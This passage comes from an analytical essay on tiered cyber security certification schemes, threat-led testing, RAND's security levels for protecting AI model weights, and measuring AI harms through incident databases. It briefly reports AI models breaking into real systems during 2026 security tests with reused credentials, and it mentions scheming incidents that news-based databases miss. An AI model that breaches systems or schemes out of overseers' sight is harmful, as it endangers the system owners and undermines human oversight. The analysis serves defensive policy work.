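| All successful attacks | 10,000 | 42 | 10.9 |
| Total loss | £99.95m | £12.2m | £5.05m |
| Share of loss from targeted attacks | 50% | 98% | 99% |

SMS codes cut the number of successful attacks by 99.6% but cut losses by only about 88%. Targeted attacks cause 98% of the remaining loss. Replacing the codes with prompts stops only about 31 more of the 10,000 attempts, but it more than halves the remaining loss.

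Persistence makes the gap much larger. If all ten targeted attackers kept going until they got in, SMS codes would still reduce the number of successful attacks by 99.5%, but losses would fall by only half. Someone who tracked only the number of incidents would barely notice whether these attackers gave up, although the difference in losses is £38 million.

The result depends heavily on how much a targeted attack costs. If it cost £50,000 instead of £5 million, SMS codes would reduce losses by more than 99%, and the count of attacks would be a good guide. Some real losses are far above £5 million, though. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026).

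This is another problem with using insurance claims to judge Cyber Essentials. The 92% reduction is in the number of claims, so a firm that lost a laptop's worth of data and one that nearly went bankrupt would count equally. Adding up the payouts would not help much either, because the free policy covers at most £25,000, which is 0.5% of the cost of a targeted attack in the example.

### State intrusions that begin with basic weaknesses

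Baseline controls can stop targeted attacks, although the UK government did not design Cyber Essentials for them. In the Google study, even the weakest of the three controls blocked about three quarters of the targeted attackers' attempts. It is more plausible that baseline controls do not stop the most capable attackers, such as the intelligence services of hostile states, but states often exploit basic weaknesses too.

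The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. It believed about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave these figures in a lecture, where he also said that far too many significant incidents were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

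The NCSC's annual review in November 2026 found that even state-linked attackers often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which the victim had not installed an available fix in time (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote access service. Cyber Essentials offers some protection against each of these, though its five controls are weak against phishing.

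The five controls would not necessarily have prevented 88% of the incidents, or even most of them. A sensible attacker uses the easiest method that works. A state that finds an old flaw in a power company's remote access system will use it and save its better tools for later. If the company had fixed the flaw, the state might have given up, or it might have worked for another month and got in some other way. Records of how attackers entered do not show which of these would have happened.

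Basic controls certainly make an attack more expensive. A hacker hired for $750 can exploit a reused password and a careless owner. An unknown browser flaw costs hundreds of times as much, even at the bottom of the quoted range. The two purchases are not equivalent, since one buys an email account and the other a way into a device. Still, the difference in price would rule out many attackers with a particular victim in mind, such as a jealous former partner or a small competitor, but not a government that wanted to be able to switch off a city's electricity.

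Governments have shown such ambitions. The UK and the European Union blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. According to The Next Web, the NCSC estimated that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. In February 2024 the NCSC co-signed an advisory about compromises of American critical infrastructure by Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state.

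These cases are good evidence that states target infrastructure, but poor evidence about baseline schemes unless we know which basic controls the victims had. If a victim had left a known flaw open, the intrusion shows only what happens without the baseline. The baseline failed if the attacker got in even though the victim had applied all five controls properly.

Earlier studies that excluded targeted attacks are not evidence that the controls fail against them. The scarcity of recorded cases where the controls stopped such attacks isn't evidence of failure either, because incident reports rarely include blocked attacks. Google's study is valuable largely because it recorded blocked attacks.

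The NCSC could fill some of this gap. Its incident team gave support in 337 cases in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. For each of them, it could record whether the five controls were in place where the attacker got in and, if so, how the attacker got past them. The results would still cover only attacks that had some success, but they would distinguish victims who lacked the controls from those breached despite having them. The NCSC could publish the totals without naming anybody.

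### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows in more detail how a persistent attacker combines methods. Hackers took $6.3 billion (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of the attack, which the company suspects was North Korean.

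In June an engineer who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what work he and his colleagues did.

In September somebody posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. The engineer had a first interview with a fictitious recruiter, and then another interviewer told him to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. It contained new malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

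On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it took over the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token, a digital pass that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers used the token from the third engineer's computer to run a malicious script. A few minutes later, Binance's wallets began sending three kinds of cryptocurrency to addresses the attackers controlled. The transfers took about four minutes.

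It is unclear whether baseline controls would have stopped this. Anti-malware software evidently failed because it did not recognise the malware. A strict list of approved applications, which Cyber Essentials accepts instead, might have blocked the assignment, but software engineers run unfamiliar code as part of their job. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster's publication that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. Limiting each person's access might not have helped either, if deploying software was part of the first engineer's job.

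So the theft is evidence that one common control can fail against a well-prepared attacker. It does not test a baseline scheme as a whole, and Binance presumably had many defences that Cyber Essentials does not require. The events in June also show why the calculation that assumes independent attempts can overstate the defender's chances. Binance dealt with the first intrusion promptly, but the attackers still gained information they could use in October.

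Muncaster reports that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only successful attack, the company stopped about 98% of the attacks it knew about. That would be an excellent result if every attack counted equally.

### How AI changes the attacker's costs

Since the spring of 2026, governments have had to decide whether baseline cyber security advice still holds when attackers can use AI. In April the British government sent an open letter to business leaders after its AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. AISI also found that leading models' hacking capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

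The letter advised businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). It asked boards to take responsibility for security, firms to use Cyber Essentials, and everyone to follow the NCSC's advice and sign up to its free warning service. A week later, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise called effective security controls the best line of defence, but also told senior leaders to ask how their organisations would cope if they had to install updates more often.

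The warnings had become more urgent by the autumn. In its annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Mercer (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure*, separates this from a second NCSC forecast, that attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology by the same date. Neither forecast is a report of an attack that has happened.

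Recorded attacks took longer to change. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still had not seen such a rise at the start of November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These statements are compatible, because some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. Even so, the reassuring evidence from September is already out of date.

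For now, AI seems to help attackers mainly by making known methods faster and cheaper. The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the AI tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. The tools did let attackers work faster, more persistently and at larger scale for less money, partly because cheap, capable open models were available.

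Targeted attacks used to differ from commodity ones in their persistence and careful preparation. A criminal who had to write each deceptive email by hand could pursue only a few people for a month, but with an AI agent doing the work might pursue thousands. Google estimated in 2019 that only one user in a million faced hack-for-hire attackers, a figure that depended on the price of hiring one.

In the earlier example, suppose cheaper preparation raises the number of targeted attacks from 10 to 100, while the number of bulk phishing attacks falls from 990 to 900. SMS codes would still stop 99.4% of all attempts, but losses from the attacks that get through would rise from £12 million to £120 million. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because attackers who target more victims will start choosing less valuable ones. Even so, a scheme's success rate could barely change while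 the people it protects became much less safe.

### Fourteen days or a few hours

Cyber Essentials gives firms 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026) responded to a new AISI finding that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking range, a practice network, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A firm can therefore meet the requirements of Cyber Essentials, which the NCSC oversees, and still fall well short of the NCSC's latest advice.

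The deadline for installing fixes is under pressure because attackers study each new fix to work out what it repairs, then attack firms that have not installed it. In 2025 the NCSC expected the short gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack to shrink further, according to Tech Monitor. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows how many days three firms are open to attack if an exploit appears ten days after the fix or one day after it.

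| When the firm installs the fix | Exploit appears on day 10 | Exploit appears on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 50 days exposed | 59 days exposed |
| Day 14 | 4 days exposed | 13 days exposed |
| Day 1 | Not exposed | Not exposed |

These figures support both the view that the basics matter more than ever and the view that the deadline is too slow. Meeting the deadline spares the slow firm 46 days of exposure in either case, and if AI lets attackers scan and attack more firms each day, avoiding each of those days matters more than it used to. But the firm that installs its updates on day 14 is now exposed for more than three times as long, even though it has done nothing differently.

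Some direct evidence also supports the case for basic protections. During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents for a similar reason, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find old weaknesses on a huge scale. This suggests that the many firms without any baseline protection still need it.

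The weakness of the 14-day deadline for fixes matters most to firms that have done what the scheme asked and believe they are reasonably safe. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reports the NCSC's concern that AI could let attackers exploit weaknesses before organisations deploy the fixes. If that becomes normal, the deadline will still prevent a lot of harm, but it will protect certified firms less than they think.

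A shorter deadline for everything would be expensive. A ten-person firm that lets its laptops update themselves may already meet it, but a hospital has to check that an update will not stop a scanner working. A reasonable compromise would be to require fixes within a day or two on systems that anyone on the internet can reach, and keep 14 days for the rest. Firms would then have a reason to take systems off the internet, as the NCSC wants. This fits Woods and Seymour's finding that attack surface was the best predictor of losses.

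A patching deadline doesn't help against a flaw that has no fix. Unknown flaws have been a tool for rich and patient attackers, mainly because such flaws are expensive. AI could eventually change that. The preview version of Mythos reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone, according to the commentary published by RUSI. An attacker with a similar model might find flaws cheaply enough to use them on anybody, which would erase much of the difference between commodity and targeted attacks.

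The same commentary argues that the danger is greatest before defenders catch up. Hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but security teams then adopted them to test their own systems. Software makers can use AI in the same way, and attackers may never get to use the flaws that makers find first. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but it warns that they will have to invest to benefit from it. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely.

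While a flaw has no fix, some attackers will get past every control at the edge of a firm's network, and the firm's losses will depend on how quickly it notices them and how far they can spread. New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to divide their networks and watch for suspicious behaviour inside them. Cyber Essentials does not require such monitoring, so a certified firm could install every fix within the hour and still have nobody looking for an intruder who got in through a flaw that had no fix.

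## Adding levels for capable attackers

Monitoring for intruders who are already inside is one of the main measures security schemes add for more capable attackers. The US military put it near the top of its tiered controls. The British government included it in a framework with two pass marks, and financial regulators have banks hire people to break in and see whether anyone notices. For AI companies, researchers at RAND started with the attackers and then worked out what defences were needed.

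### The Pentagon's ladder

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the government). Since 2016, any company holding non-public information about a federal contract has had to meet 15 security requirements. Defence contractors have had to meet 110 if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data about a weapon part. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the rules consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

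The Department of Defense had mostly taken contractors' word for their security. Its own assessors had checked only 357 organisations by the time it published *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the current scheme. CMMC was meant to verify contractors' claims. The first version, in 2020, had five levels and drew about 750 public comments. The department later cut the number of levels to three.

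| Level | Information the company holds | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

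Level 2 mainly adds controls to level 1. Within level 2, using a private assessor adds only checking, as Cyber Essentials Plus does in Britain. Level 3 adds both controls and checking.

The 24 extra requirements come from a list of 35 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, wrote to counter "advanced persistent threats". These are well-resourced attackers, often states, that try to stay inside a network for a long time. NIST assumed that such attackers would sometimes get in, so much of its list is about finding them and limiting the damage. A level 3 company must staff a security operations centre around the clock, search its own network for intruders, and have a response team that can deploy within 24 hours. It must also run penetration tests at least once a year, in which hired experts try to break in.

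The required level depends on how sensitive the officials running the contract judge the information to be. Sensitivity is a sensible proxy for who is likely to attack, because a foreign intelligence service presumably chooses contractors for what they know. A twelve-person firm with critical missile data needs the same level as a large manufacturer with the same data.

But a level 3 certificate only shows that an assessor found the 134 requirements in place. A company meets the penetration testing requirement by running the tests, whether or not the testers got in. At level 2, a company can get a conditional pass with a score of 80% if the gaps are of a permitted kind and it closes them within 180 days. This is reasonable for a company that is nearly finished, but an attacker targeting the company would look for those gaps.

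### Suspending the upper levels

The department planned to introduce CMMC in phases over three years. Self-assessments began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025, and private level 2 assessments were due to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that second phase. The suspension also covers all later milestones (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). Officials are now removing private level 2 assessments and all level 3 requirements from open tenders, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

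The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of War is enforcing them through self-assessments and a few government-led assessments, and says on its website that CMMC itself may now require only self-assessments. So only the lower levels of the best-known tiered scheme in cyber security are currently in use, although Fuentes and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, think officials can still ask for a private assessment at their discretion.

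The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. The shortage was foreseeable. About 80,000 contractors needed level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, and GAO had found in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem and that frequent use could undermine the purpose of verification.

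The quality of assessors was a problem, as well as their number. A 2025 audit found that the department had not effectively checked whether assessment firms met its eligibility rules before authorising them, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

The cost argument is less clear. The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with a private assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Dropping the private assessor would therefore save about a third. The rest is largely the cost of meeting and documenting requirements that have applied to contractors since 2016. A firm that had reported its compliance truthfully should already have paid much of that, so a large bill for CMMC may partly reflect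 how many firms had not complied.

Other estimates are much lower. Fuentes and colleagues give about $105,000 for a private assessment and $148,200 for a small business to fix its gaps in the first year. Level 3 costs much more. When the department proposed the current rule in December 2023, it estimated that a small firm would spend $2.7 million putting the extra controls in place and $490,000 a year running them.

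The department has published no comparison of breaches at firms with and without a given level, which would help show whether the scheme keeps attackers out. Level 3 has barely existed long enough for such a comparison. In July, six years after launching the scheme, the department asked contractors which controls work best in practice and whether self-assessments improve security at all, which suggests it had not measured either.

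The responses are unlikely to settle the matter. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 arrived, running to over 10,000 pages, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Most respondents have to pay for compliance, so their support is better evidence of the burden than of the benefit. The scheme's defenders have interests too. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, calls its market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy" and wants to cut duplicated paperwork.

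There is better evidence that self-assessment alone is unreliable. Besides the inspector general's findings in 2019, Fuentes and colleagues cite a $4.6 million settlement with a contractor that had submitted inflated security scores. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly misreports its compliance can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposes it can receive a share of the money. This gives managers a strong reason to be honest, but only if somebody is likely to discover the misreporting. It also doesn't help when a manager sincerely believes that a misconfigured system is secure.

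Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. Davies wants the scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That would work better against a persistent attacker than a three-year certificate does. But the department also asked for ideas on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", in the words of the SBA Office of Advocacy, even though CMMC was created to replace self-attestation.

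### One framework with two profiles

Britain's NCSC took a different approach for organisations such as power companies, hospitals and water suppliers. Its Cyber Assessment Framework, first published in 2018, describes around 40 outcomes that a well-defended organisation should achieve. They fall under four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting incidents and limiting their impact.

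Cyber Essentials sets a 14-day deadline, whereas assessors using the framework judge whether the organisation manages known vulnerabilities well enough to protect its essential service. A hospital that could not update a scanner for two months would fail the 14-day rule, but under the framework it could isolate the scanner, monitor the traffic to it and argue that it had still achieved the outcome. The NCSC lists indicators of good and bad practice for each outcome but tells assessors not to treat them as a checklist.

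Each level has a profile, which sets the outcomes an organisation must fully achieve and those it need only partly achieve. The British government's assurance scheme, GovAssure, has a baseline profile and an enhanced one, and officials assign one of them to each critical system. An organisation that moves up to the enhanced profile keeps the same framework and vocabulary, and much of its existing evidence. It has to do better on outcomes, such as detection, that matter against a stronger attacker.

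This avoids one weakness of a ladder, which is that a company can satisfy every item and still be easy to attack because the items do not fit its circumstances. But the assessor needs much more skill. Almost anyone can check whether a fix was installed within 14 days. An assessor needs to know hospital networks and how states attack them to judge whether a hospital's workaround would withstand a state's attack, and two assessors with that knowledge may still disagree.

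The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, reported in January 2025 that GovAssure's independent reviewers had examined 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps, with several fundamental controls at low levels of maturity. This is good evidence that the review was worth doing, but no published study has tested whether systems meeting the enhanced profile suffer fewer or milder attacks than those meeting the baseline. The distinction between the profiles is therefore based on the NCSC's judgement about what capable attackers do.

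### Hiring people to attack

Financial regulators have gone further and asked firms to undergo simulated attacks. The Bank of England launched CBEST, its programme of threat-led testing, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the EU's most important financial firms to run such a test, normally every three years.

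An ordinary penetration test looks for weaknesses in a system. A threat-led test begins with a particular kind of attacker. Suppose the firm is a large bank:

1. A small control group inside the bank agrees with the regulator which services to test, such as payments. Nobody else at the bank knows.
2. An outside intelligence company researches who would want to attack those services and how they usually work, and writes realistic scenarios.
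3. A team of testers carries out the scenarios against the bank's live systems. Under the EU rules this phase lasts at least 12 weeks.
4. The testers and the bank's defenders then go through the attack together, and the bank agrees a plan to fix what went wrong.

The secrecy matters because the test covers people as well as technology, and defenders who know about a test will look harder at every alert.

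Testers also have much less time than a real attacker. The thieves who robbed Binance spent at least four months on it, and a state might spend years. To make up for this, the control group can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a working account on an employee's laptop. The test can then show what happens after a successful phishing email without waiting for one to succeed. This shortcut is sensible because a bank's losses usually depend most on how far an intruder can get.

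Testers still differ from real attackers because they may not bribe or threaten staff or endanger the bank's services, and they will rarely use an unknown software flaw worth a million dollars on a single client.

A threat-led test has no pass mark. The regulator confirms that the bank ran the test properly, and the findings show how well the bank prevented, noticed and contained each attack. British regulators publish the recurring weaknesses found in CBEST tests, which include poorly configured or outdated systems, weak passwords and patchy monitoring. So even at some of the country's best-funded companies, testers imitating sophisticated attackers often succeed by exploiting basic weaknesses. The NCSC has seen the same in state attacks on infrastructure.

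These summaries show that the tests find real ways into banks' systems. It is unknown whether banks that go through the tests lose less to real attackers, because regulators have not published a comparison. A simple comparison with smaller, untested banks would have the same selection problem as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. If a certain kind of attacker would beat a bank's defences half the time, the bank still has a 50% chance of passing one test against that kind of attacker. It would have only a one in eight chance of passing three in a row, but at one test every three years, three tests would take at least six years, and by then the bank would have replaced many of the systems covered by the first. A failed test is much more informative, because it shows a specific route that the bank can close.

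The results depend heavily on the testers. The EU rules require an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. Outside finance, buyers have had less to help them judge testers. NCSC's *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*, a blog post that introduced the documents for a new scheme in September 2026, warns that the quality of services on the market varies significantly. The scheme sets out what good simulation looks like and how assured providers can deliver it. It assures the companies that run the simulations, so their clients get a credible test but no badge to show their own customers. The NCSC calls simulation one of the most effective ways to learn how an organisation would fare against a capable attacker, which is plausible but is an expert opinion.

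### Levels defined by the attacker

The most direct attempt to build a scale around attackers concerns AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anybody who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They then proposed five security levels (SLs). Each is the level at which a developer could probably stop a given class of attacker:

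| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
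| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest, and the kind of defence changes too. Defences at the lower levels closely resemble a good corporate security programme. At higher levels, the developer keeps the weights on very few systems, cuts the number of people who can reach them, and treats its own staff as a possible threat. Protection against the strongest states would include fully isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave a building, so that copying a huge file would take too long to go unnoticed. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would require government help.

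Defining a level by its attacker has a large advantage when attacks are changing quickly, because the level becomes harder to meet as attackers improve. CMMC still uses the second revision of its list of 110 requirements, which dates from 2020, although NIST published a third in 2024. A company that meets the old list keeps its level regardless of how attacks have changed. But if AI lets one person do with $10,000 what used to take a team and $1 million, a developer that could stop one person with $10,000 in 2024 may no longer be at SL2, even though it has changed nothing.

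The disadvantage is that somebody has to work out whether the developer would stop the attacker. Nevo and colleagues recommended measures for each level, drawing on past attacks and the opinions of security experts. Many of the attack methods have been used in the real world, so the list of threats has a solid basis. But the claim that a particular set of measures would defeat a hundred specialists with $10 million is untested expert judgement, and the experts consulted disagreed widely about how feasible some attacks were.

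AI companies have nonetheless taken up the scale. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic uses its own levels but also defines them partly by attacker. The security standard it activated with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company.

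Governments have been more cautious. A March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers of the riskiest models to meet at least SL3. The final version, published in July, instead has each developer state which attackers its security is meant to stop. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no security level. In both places developers must now explain their security, which is useful, but two developers can comply while preparing for very different attackers.

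A level written into a company's policy is also only a target. None of these documents reports an independent test showing that a developer has reached it.

### From controls present to attack resisted

RAND's scale gives a rough idea of how much a test can prove. A 12-week exercise by a few experienced professionals resembles the attack that SL3 is meant to withstand, or perhaps a slightly smaller one. If the testers fail, that is some direct evidence that the defences can resist criminal syndicates. It is much weaker evidence for SL4, even if the testers are given a head start, and nobody can commission a realistic test for SL5, which would take a thousand people and a billion dollars.

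Government testers could get closer, because they know methods that private firms do not. The strictest option for AI developers in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) combines goals for resisting states with independent penetration tests by the government. Beyond that point, assurance has to rest on the design. An assessor can confirm that a network has no outside connection, or calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out through a deliberately slow link. Such an argument can be strong, but it depends on assumptions that a bribed engineer with a storage device might break.

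So the kind of proof changes as you move up these schemes. At the bottom, an assessor can be fairly sure about a modest claim, such as that a company has installed its updates. In the middle, testers can try the attack itself. At the top, the claim matters most, but the evidence is again indirect.

The supply of skilled people also limits an upper tier. CMMC ran short of assessors even for checking a published list of 110 requirements. Judging outcomes or imitating a state attacker takes rarer skills, so if a scheme sends too many organisations to its upper tier, either they will have to wait or the scheme will have to lower its standards for assessors. Reserving the tier for a small number of organisations, as EU financial regulators do, makes the shortage easier to manage.

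Outsiders also see less of the evidence as it gets better. Anybody can read the CMMC requirements, and publishing them does little harm because they describe general good practice. A report on how testers reached a bank's payment system would show a thief how to do the same, so only the bank, the testers and the regulator see it. The bank's customers have to trust that the regulator read it carefully and made the bank fix the weaknesses the testers found.

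## Separating AI harms that can be counted from those that cannot

Cyber attacks are common enough that researchers could compare the losses of certified and uncertified firms, even if nobody has published a good comparison. Some AI harms are just as common, while others have never happened. A scheme's designers have to separate the two early, because they can correct mistakes about unfair loan refusals as they gain experience, but would learn of mistakes about engineered epidemics too late to help.

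### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts. Globaia keeps its own curated list but quotes Stanford's AI Index for yearly totals, which were below 100 incidents until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and holds about 17,629 "incidents and hazards".

These totals mix very different things. Incident 1697 on the AI Incident Database's home page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The OECD's hazards are potential dangers, and one entry from September 2026 is a warning from China's minister of state security. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American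 cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 77 matches, only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The databases also miss many incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with company filings, warns that relying on media reports over-represents large, English-speaking firms. Reporters also prefer stories with a victim. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases are therefore likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody died, even though these may matter most to people worried about losing control of AI. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its work as "always a fraction" of what happens.

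Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but editors may lose interest as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing under-reporting is by far the larger effect. It also notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one. These databases can show that a kind of harm exists and roughly how it comes about, but they are a poor basis for claiming that it has become, say, twice as common.

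### Turning counts into rates

Finding out whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use requires dividing the amount of harm by the number of opportunities for it. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for American users who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted conversations with bad replies, which are far more common than deaths.

OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often successive models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots:

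| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two thirds, but each conversation became safer. The AI Incident Database would have shown only an increase, with matching entries rising from two to twelve.

The estimates in the millions are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad replies in "challenging" conversations but the calculation applies its results to all conversations of this type and to other companies' chatbots. The trend is more reliable, though still uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell at 59%, and the probability that the rate of harm rose at 10%. In the remaining cases, the data were too uncertain to classify.

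This harm can be counted, but mainly by the companies that hold the conversations. Similarly, harm from our lender's decisions can be counted mainly by the lender, which has thousands of them on file. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers accountable while the detailed records stay inside the company. New reporting duties may help a little, but Mengesha and colleagues do not expect them to add much public data.

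### Sorting harms

Assessors can measure a harm from experience only if it occurs often enough. Whether it is acceptable to wait for that experience depends on how large the harm is and whether it can be reversed. Waiting is easier to accept for a refused loan, which the lender can reconsider, than for a death. It also matters who can prevent the harm, since there is little point in assessing a firm that cannot fix the problem.

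The table applies these questions to five harms. The figure for arrests comes from an American Civil Liberties Union page that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The information on the leaked images comes from Mills (2026), a report in *Scoop* on security incidents at AI companies.

| Harm | How often | Size and reversibility | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair loan refusals | Thousands of decisions per lender to check | Usually small and reversible | The lender can detect them, but the developer may have to fix the model |
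| Bad chatbot replies about self-harm | Perhaps millions a year in the US | Often no lasting harm, occasionally a death | Mainly the developer |
| Wrongful arrests after police relied on facial recognition | More than a dozen known in the US | Serious for one person, partly reversible | Mainly the police force |
| AI agents posting users' images online | One known leak of 53 images | Moderate, hard to reverse once others have copies | The developer |
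| An epidemic started with a model's help | None known | Possibly millions of deaths | Mainly the developer |

Loan refusals and chatbot replies are numerous enough that the people running a scheme can use statistics to improve it. Too few wrongful arrests are known for that, but investigators can examine each one, and a police force can stop making arrests based only on a facial recognition match without first testing the new rule in a trial. If AI helped someone cause an epidemic, there would be nothing to count or investigate until it was too late to prevent it.

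### Harms that resist sorting

Fraud is common, and each theft may be small. But 100,000 thefts of £500 cost £50 million, as much as ten of the £5 million targeted attacks in the earlier example. Whether fraud looks routine or very serious therefore depends on whether you judge it by the single theft or by the total.

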